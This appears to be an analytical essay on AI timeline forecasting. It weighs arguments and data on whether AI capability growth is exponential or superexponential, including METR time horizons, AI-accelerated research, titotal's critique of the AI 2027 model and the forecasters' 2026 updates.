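#### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

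Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from these data that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The dates depend on how the share is assumed to grow. If it was 1% in February and rises in a straight line through 26%, it passes 50% in February 2027 and 90% near the end of that year. If it follows an S-curve through the same two figures, it passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% around the start of February 2027.

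Neither path shows how fast the models themselves improve. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people worked no faster on the rest, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people supervise the work that Claude leads.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra makes the most detailed argument that the doubled pace could lead to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report. Her argument has six premises:

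1. Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast over the past year.
2. AI is now the main reason for the faster pace.
3. Ability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Since growth in compute has not sped up, efficiency must be growing more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2 to 3 times.
4. Finding better algorithms depends about equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. To achieve that growth without extra experiments, AI must make the researchers 4 to 9 times as productive.
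5. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's help must keep growing to maintain the new pace. By now it may have reached about tenfold.
6. Better models will speed up researchers even more, and those researchers will produce still better models. This is the premise that acceleration compounds.

The AECI data support the claim that the pace has doubled, at least on checkable tasks. The claim about AI's role depends on evidence that is not public.

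If other sources of progress contribute at the same rate as before, algorithmic efficiency must grow three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress if it used to provide half of that progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to provide two thirds.

The estimate for labour is much less certain, because it depends on how much labour matters compared with experiments. If efficiency is growing 2.5 times as fast and the two matter equally, researchers must be about 6 times (2.5²) as productive. That figure falls to 3.7 if labour has a weight of 70% and rises to 21 if it has a weight of 30%. Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, but both numbers are so rough that the match is weak support for either.

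The premise about easier ideas makes the one about compounding harder to support. If AI's help has to grow just to keep the pace of progress constant, growing help does not show that the pace is rising. For the pace to rise, AI's help has to grow faster than ideas get harder to find.

Suppose, roughly, that research effort used to triple each year, just enough to keep efficiency growing at its old rate. For efficiency to keep growing 2.5 times as fast, effort must multiply by 3^2.5, or about 16, each year. If hiring and new chips still provide a factor of three, AI must provide another factor of about 5.2. Labour counts for only half of research effort in Cotra's calculation, so AI's multiplier on labour must grow by the square of this, about 27-fold a year.

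The staff polls suggest slower growth. If the reported gain doubled in four months, it grew at a rate of eightfold a year, well short of the required 27-fold, and the pace of progress would start to fall. But if efficiency is growing only twice as fast as before, the required growth drops to ninefold, close to the polls' figure. Whether acceleration compounds therefore depends on small differences between numbers that nobody has measured well.

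METR's findings on bottlenecks offer some support for compounding. METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would stop further progress in the next twelve months, and it sees a significant risk that better models will bring even faster acceleration. But it says that it may have missed important bottlenecks and that its view of them changed several times as it got more detailed information. The lack of known bottlenecks makes compounding possible but doesn't show how strong the feedback is.

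### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that benchmark trends badly misrepresent how AI performs in real research. His evidence is published data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on how often their models succeed at internal research tasks of different lengths. In September, OpenAI released monthly figures for January to July 2026, and in November it released a longer series that used a revised method. Google's figures cover a single period.

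By Naam's reading, the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the models' tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's time horizons give 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which he calculates are 33 and 41 times too long, respectively.

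Part of this gap comes from whose time each measurement uses. METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while Naam notes that an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times as fast. If the company figures reflect experts' times, the gaps could shrink from 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4 times. The remaining difference would be about two doublings, or seven to eight months of progress at METR's recent pace.

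A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which rose much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the original AI 2027 scenario predicted.

Four months is a short period for such a comparison. At METR's recent pace, the horizon should have slightly more than doubled. If success falls off with task length as gradually as it does for recent models on METR's tasks, a doubling would raise the success rate at a given length from 80% to only about 86%. A modest change in the work researchers give their models could hide that increase. Researchers also tend to try harder tasks as models improve, which lowers the success rate even when a model could do the old tasks more reliably.

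The data raise doubts about forecasts that convert index scores into hours. Todd, for example, used the AECI to estimate that the best models can do tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. If the AECI mainly reflects checkable tasks, the index could rise faster without an equally fast rise in the length of ordinary research tasks that models can complete.

Short horizons on real work are compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic. METR's interviewees said the gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. A researcher can often check fifteen minutes of work quickly and ask for another attempt if it is wrong, so a model can be very useful without completing long projects. A tenfold gain in labour is harder to reconcile with Naam's figures, because researchers would also have to save most of the time they spend on planning, checking and interpretation. But Cotra's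 estimate is for Anthropic, which has not published comparable data on real tasks.

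## Arguments for superexponential growth that do not rest on past data

The forecasters best known for expecting superexponential growth do not claim that past data prove it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued online that it was unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters replied that they mostly agreed with him about the data, which hardly distinguish a superexponential curve from an exponential one. They include a superexponential curve mainly for conceptual reasons. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from late 2025, takes the same position on the recent speed-up in METR's record.

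The forecasters rely on three arguments. Two imply that time horizons would grow superexponentially even if AI gave researchers no help, and the third is that AI will speed up research. To separate these effects, the forecasters measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If horizons are inherently superexponential, each doubling of the time horizon needs a smaller percentage increase in effective compute than the last. If AI speeds up research, effective compute grows faster.

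Inherently superexponential growth in time horizons should look different in the records from growth caused by faster research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles. If so, inherently superexponential horizons would curve upward while the ECI rose in a straight line, whereas faster research would make both curve upward.

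### A system that can do every human task

Kwa and colleagues included a short version of this argument in METR's original paper:

1. A fully general AI system can complete every task that human experts can, however long it takes them, with a success rate of at least, say, 80%.
2. Its 80% horizon is therefore infinite.
3. An exponential curve is finite on every date.
4. So if anyone ever builds such a system, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

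The conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not establish when growth would become superexponential. Horizons could grow exponentially until shortly before the system arrives and then jump. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would reach the length of a 40-year career in eleven doublings, or a little over three years. Growth could therefore stay exponential until horizons covered nearly everything one person ever does.

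Critics also respond that if exponential growth can never produce such a system, the present path may not lead to one. The argument also doesn't necessarily justify an earlier forecast. Someone who thought a ten-year horizon would be enough for AGI, and now decides that the horizon must be infinite, has added a milestone and should expect AGI later.

The second premise is also open to doubt. METR measures how often a system succeeds, not whether it does better than people. A system could beat every expert on tasks of every length and still succeed less often on longer tasks, until its success rate fell below 80%. Lifland and Jurkovic conceded in 2025 that horizons might never become infinite under this definition.

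The AI Futures Project now thinks they probably would. It requires an AI system to work as fast as a person but gives it more time and computing power for longer tasks. The system's success rate might then rise with task length, or fall but level off above 80%. Lifland supports this with a thought experiment about human programmers sped up a hundredfold. If an ordinary programmer has a 2% chance of finishing a task in time, a sped-up programmer could make a hundred attempts, which would give an 87% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. But the programmer must recognise the successful attempt, and AI models' repeated attempts at METR's tasks show that real attempts are far from independent.

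Very long tasks are also hard to define, in part because METR times only successful attempts. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but many other skilled mathematicians had failed, so calling it a seven-year task greatly understates its difficulty. A system that completed half of all tasks that take successful people ten years might already outperform any human expert, even though its horizon would be finite.

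An infinite time horizon might tell us little about the pace of progress, as a chess comparison from the LessWrong discussion of METR's result shows. Suppose someone had recorded how long a grandmaster needed to think per move to beat the best computer. That time would have risen steadily and then shot up to infinity once no amount of thinking was enough, even if the computers' playing strength had improved at a constant rate.

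### Fewer new skills for longer tasks

The forecaster who replied to Hilton put more weight on an argument about skills. If an AI system can do one-day tasks but not ten-day tasks, it must lack some skill that matters only for the longer ones. Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that there are few such skills. Going from six-minute to one-hour tasks requires many new skills, but someone who can work well for a day already has most of the skills needed to work for ten. If AI systems acquire skills at a steady rate, their horizons should therefore grow faster and faster.

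Lifland says the skills that matter most for long tasks are planning, breaking work into parts, sensing which directions are promising, and noticing and correcting mistakes. A person uses these skills repeatedly in a single project, so improving any of them helps at many points.

A simple model shows how this could work. The philosopher Toby Ord treats a long task as a chain of short steps, any of which can ruin the whole. Suppose a system makes a fatal mistake in 1% of working hours unless it catches the mistake in time. Its 50% horizon is about 69 hours if it catches none, and grows as follows:

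| Share of mistakes caught | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 139 hours |
| 60% | 173 hours |
| 70% | 231 hours |
| 80% | 347 hours |
| 90% | 693 hours |
| 100% | infinite |

If the share of mistakes that the system catches rises in equal steps, each step multiplies the horizon by more than the last, and growth is superexponential. If the share it misses halves every year instead, the horizon doubles every year and growth is only exponential. Neither side offers measurements of how these shares change.

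Hilton has suggested a different model, in which a long task is about as hard as its hardest step. A task with twice as many steps is more likely to include a very hard one. The chance of success is

p(success) = m / (m + n)

where n is the number of steps and m is a measure of the model's ability. The 50% horizon is reached when n equals m, so every doubling of the horizon needs the same proportional increase in m, at any length. Hilton proposed the model to explain the shape of METR's success curve, but it also shows how long tasks could go on getting harder without any slackening.

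The assumption that AI systems learn skills at a steady rate is also uncertain. The physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that tutorials and worked examples are much more common for short tasks than for long ones. Current AI systems need a lot of training data, so they may learn the skills for long tasks more slowly, even if there are fewer of those skills to learn.

Another objection is that METR's tasks differ from real projects. A company can hire someone for years after a week's trial, because people who do well for a week usually do well for longer. AI systems can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs, and METR's one-day tasks are closer to trial assignments than to an ordinary day's work. A system that can do a week of someone's job might soon manage a year of it, but by the time it can do that week, its measured horizon could already be several months.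 Naam finds that horizons on companies' real research are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest, which is consistent with this. The skills argument could therefore be right even if the upward curve starts much later than METR's chart seems to imply.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The remaining argument is that AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them even more. This argument doesn't assume anything about how difficult long tasks are. The main objection is diminishing returns, and existing estimates for the growth equation don't show whether AI's help can outpace those diminishing returns.

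Better algorithms also don't help until a company has trained a model with them. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model only in August 2026, which made its fastest scenarios less likely.

The project's forecasts apply this feedback to every curve, so even a horizon that grows exponentially with effective compute grows superexponentially with time. After titotal complained that calling such a curve "exponential" was misleading, the forecasters added the words "before taking into account AI R&D automation".

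### One number for the shape of the curve

The AI Futures Project expresses the first two arguments as one number, d. This is the same ratio between successive doublings as before, but measured in effective compute instead of time. Growth is superexponential in effective compute if d is below 1 and slower than exponential if d is above 1. The table shows how d changes Lifland's 2025 forecast, which started from 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The table assumes that effective compute grows steadily and leaves out any help from AI.

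| d | Months to a ten-year horizon | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 109 | spring 2034 |
| 1 | 73 | spring 2031 |
| 0.95 | 51 | mid-2029 |
| 0.92 | 42 | autumn 2028 |
| 0.9 | 37 | spring 2028 |
| 0.85 | 28 | summer 2027 |
| 0.7 | 15 | June 2026 |

A change of 0.05 in d can move the date by nine months to three years. When d is low, the target has little effect on the date. Raising the target from ten years to a hundred adds 15 months if d is 1, but about two and a half months if d is 0.9.

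The 2025 forecast set d to 0.9 in its superexponential case without considering many alternatives. Lifland later compared the difficulty of different doublings from his own programming experience, without looking at what his answers implied for d. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93. Comparing that second step with the step from one year to four years gave about 0.7.

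These answers suggest that d falls as tasks get longer, and Lifland expects the effect to become substantial for tasks that take between weeks and months. METR's data barely extend to tasks that take a working week. If he is right, the existing data could be almost perfectly exponential and provide no information about the curve he expects. The project found no equally simple formula that matched his intuitions better, so it kept a single value of d, with a central estimate of 0.92. It rejected 0.7 partly because it fits past data badly.

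### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal's long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model appeared in June 2025. It included two curves that fit METR's data almost equally well, each with three adjustable numbers and both superexponential. One reaches infinity by 2030, while the other predicts a horizon of only a few months by then. titotal argued that neither the data nor the conceptual arguments justified choosing the first type of curve, let alone giving it 40% or more of the probability.

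The critique also pointed out that the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user had changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median date of 2035 for a superhuman coder.

AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the systems already are. For instance, if a doubling takes 4.5 months at 15 minutes and d is 0.9, a doubling would have taken about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds. But the forecast then depends heavily on the current doubling time, which is hard to measure.

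The most consequential mistake that titotal found was in how the model represented AI's help with research. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Between those points, the code multiplied the whole speed by a fixed factor for each unit of progress, but Lifland had meant to multiply only the part above 1, which is the gain from AI. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code gave a speed of 3.06 instead of 1.87. When titotal ran it backwards to 2022, it gave a speed of about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down.

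Fixing this moved the median date by nine months. After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small changes by the forecasters, Lifland's median under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

It also dropped an argument about shrinking delays between training and release, after titotal showed that this trend would, if anything, make recent progress look faster than it was. But the forecasters now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability above the original 45%.

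The superexponential curve fits old data better when the corrected model is run backwards, though the project credits much of this to luck. The comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks. METR's data suggest that GPT-2's 80% horizon was a fraction of a second. Traced back from 15 minutes in March 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives about a hundredth of a second, which is much too short. The superexponential curve with d at 0.9 gives a much closer figure of about 1.6 seconds, but a constant doubling time of seven months gives about 0.7 seconds, which is closer still. The test therefore counts against extending the recent pace into the past, but a trend with a single speed-up would pass it easily.

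The AI Futures Project's next model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. The forecasters attribute much of that change to lower estimates of how much AI would help before full automation. The new model's date still ranges from 2028 to 2050, depending on the curve.

The two sides also disagree about how much to rely on such models. titotal advises people to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty and not to base their actions on a particular forecast date. The forecasters agree about choosing such plans, but reply that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

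### The 2025 curves and later measurements

New data are a fairer test than old data, and supporters of AI 2027 compared new results with its forecast within weeks. When OpenAI's new models beat the seven-month trend in spring 2025, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, wrote that they fell on the faster curve he and his colleagues had predicted. Kokotajlo said it was "way too early to call" but the results seemed consistent with superexponential growth.

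The curve they used was a simplified illustration, not output from the forecasting model. It assumed each doubling would be 15% easier than the last, and the forecasters later found a mistake in the code that drew it. AI Futures Project apologised for the error and acknowledged that the new results were mostly evidence about the speed of doubling, not about whether doublings were getting shorter.

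Under the 2025 parameters, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 would have grown by November to about 51 minutes if the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, or 54 minutes if each doubling was 10% shorter than the last. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 42 minutes. Both predictions were slightly too high, and the three-minute difference between them was far too small to test.

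The difference grows with time. The next table applies the same parameters to 50% horizons, starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and again assuming no help from AI.

| Date | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 25 hours | 42 hours | 0.7 |
| April 2027 | 74 hours | 276 hours | 1.9 |
| October 2027 | 186 hours | 2,500 hours | 3.8 |

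The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, is very close to the superexponential prediction. But the curves on either side are also within 0.7 doublings of the result, which is less than METR's error on a recent model. For example, if each doubling were 15% shorter than the last, the prediction for September 2026 would be about 65 hours. A constant doubling time of 3.8 months would also have given 40 hours, so the result is stronger evidence against a constant 4.5 months than for a shrinking doubling time. By late 2027 the predictions will be far enough apart that even a large measurement error should not hide the difference, provided METR has tasks long enough to measure it.

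Some superexponential curves have already proved wrong. For example, a curve with d at 0.7 and a first doubling of 4.5 months implied an infinite horizon by June 2026. This doesn't refute Lifland's suggestion that d falls to about 0.7 for tasks that take months or years, because no model has reached that range.

Forecasts from outside the project show a similar pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of predictions with 18 months of progress. Forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. This is good evidence that people underestimated the pace of progress, but they would also have done so if the pace had been constant and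 faster than they expected.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario includes predictions about many things besides task lengths. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged in autumn 2025 that events were about one month behind the scenario, but noted that the early predictions were the easiest to verify.

By August 2026 the gap had grown. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. AI's contribution to research was much further behind than the other measures. The update attributes part of this lag to a changed baseline, because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they published the scenario. An overall score of this kind is weak evidence about the shape of growth, because a scenario can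 be right about investment and benchmark scores but wrong about the feedback that is supposed to make progress accelerate.

In the same update, the forecasters moved away from time horizons, writing that the method had "huge weaknesses", including the disagreement over how superexponential the trend would be. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, reaching 19 in May 2028.

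With so few doublings, the shape of the curve matters much less. Making each doubling 10% shorter would bring the date forward by only about three months. The starting value matters more, and it comes partly from staff surveys. If the present uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give a date of spring 2030.

The three forecasters' overall median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). They shared a model and most of their evidence, so the gap of more than two years comes largely from differences in judgement. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the end of 2025 and April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

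### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts again within three months. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI's help with research was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

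The forecasters looked for the cause of their error but reached no firm conclusion. If METR's estimate is right, the error supports the argument that AI speeds up research, at least at one company. It doesn't confirm their model's assumptions about horizons, because the model included superexponential growth and still predicted too little acceleration. It also isn't direct evidence about whether a ten-day task needs few skills beyond those a one-day task needs.

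The update's main forecast is the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group used several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | late 2027 |
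| Extend staff-reported productivity gains exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Use the full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold effect in November | February 2027 |

When the group also required the model's runs to match an effect of 1.2 in May, the last date moved later. So two rough estimates of AI's help, six months apart, were enough to change the forecast.

Zvi, who writes the thezvi blog, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to the assessment, and warns that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date.

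The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration from automation but still gives a date in 2027. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives that year, that alone won't show that growth was superexponential, because one lasting speed-up could have been enough. If it doesn't arrive, the forecasters may have misjudged what such a system requires, or a company may have deliberately slowed down, a possibility their forecast explicitly excludes.
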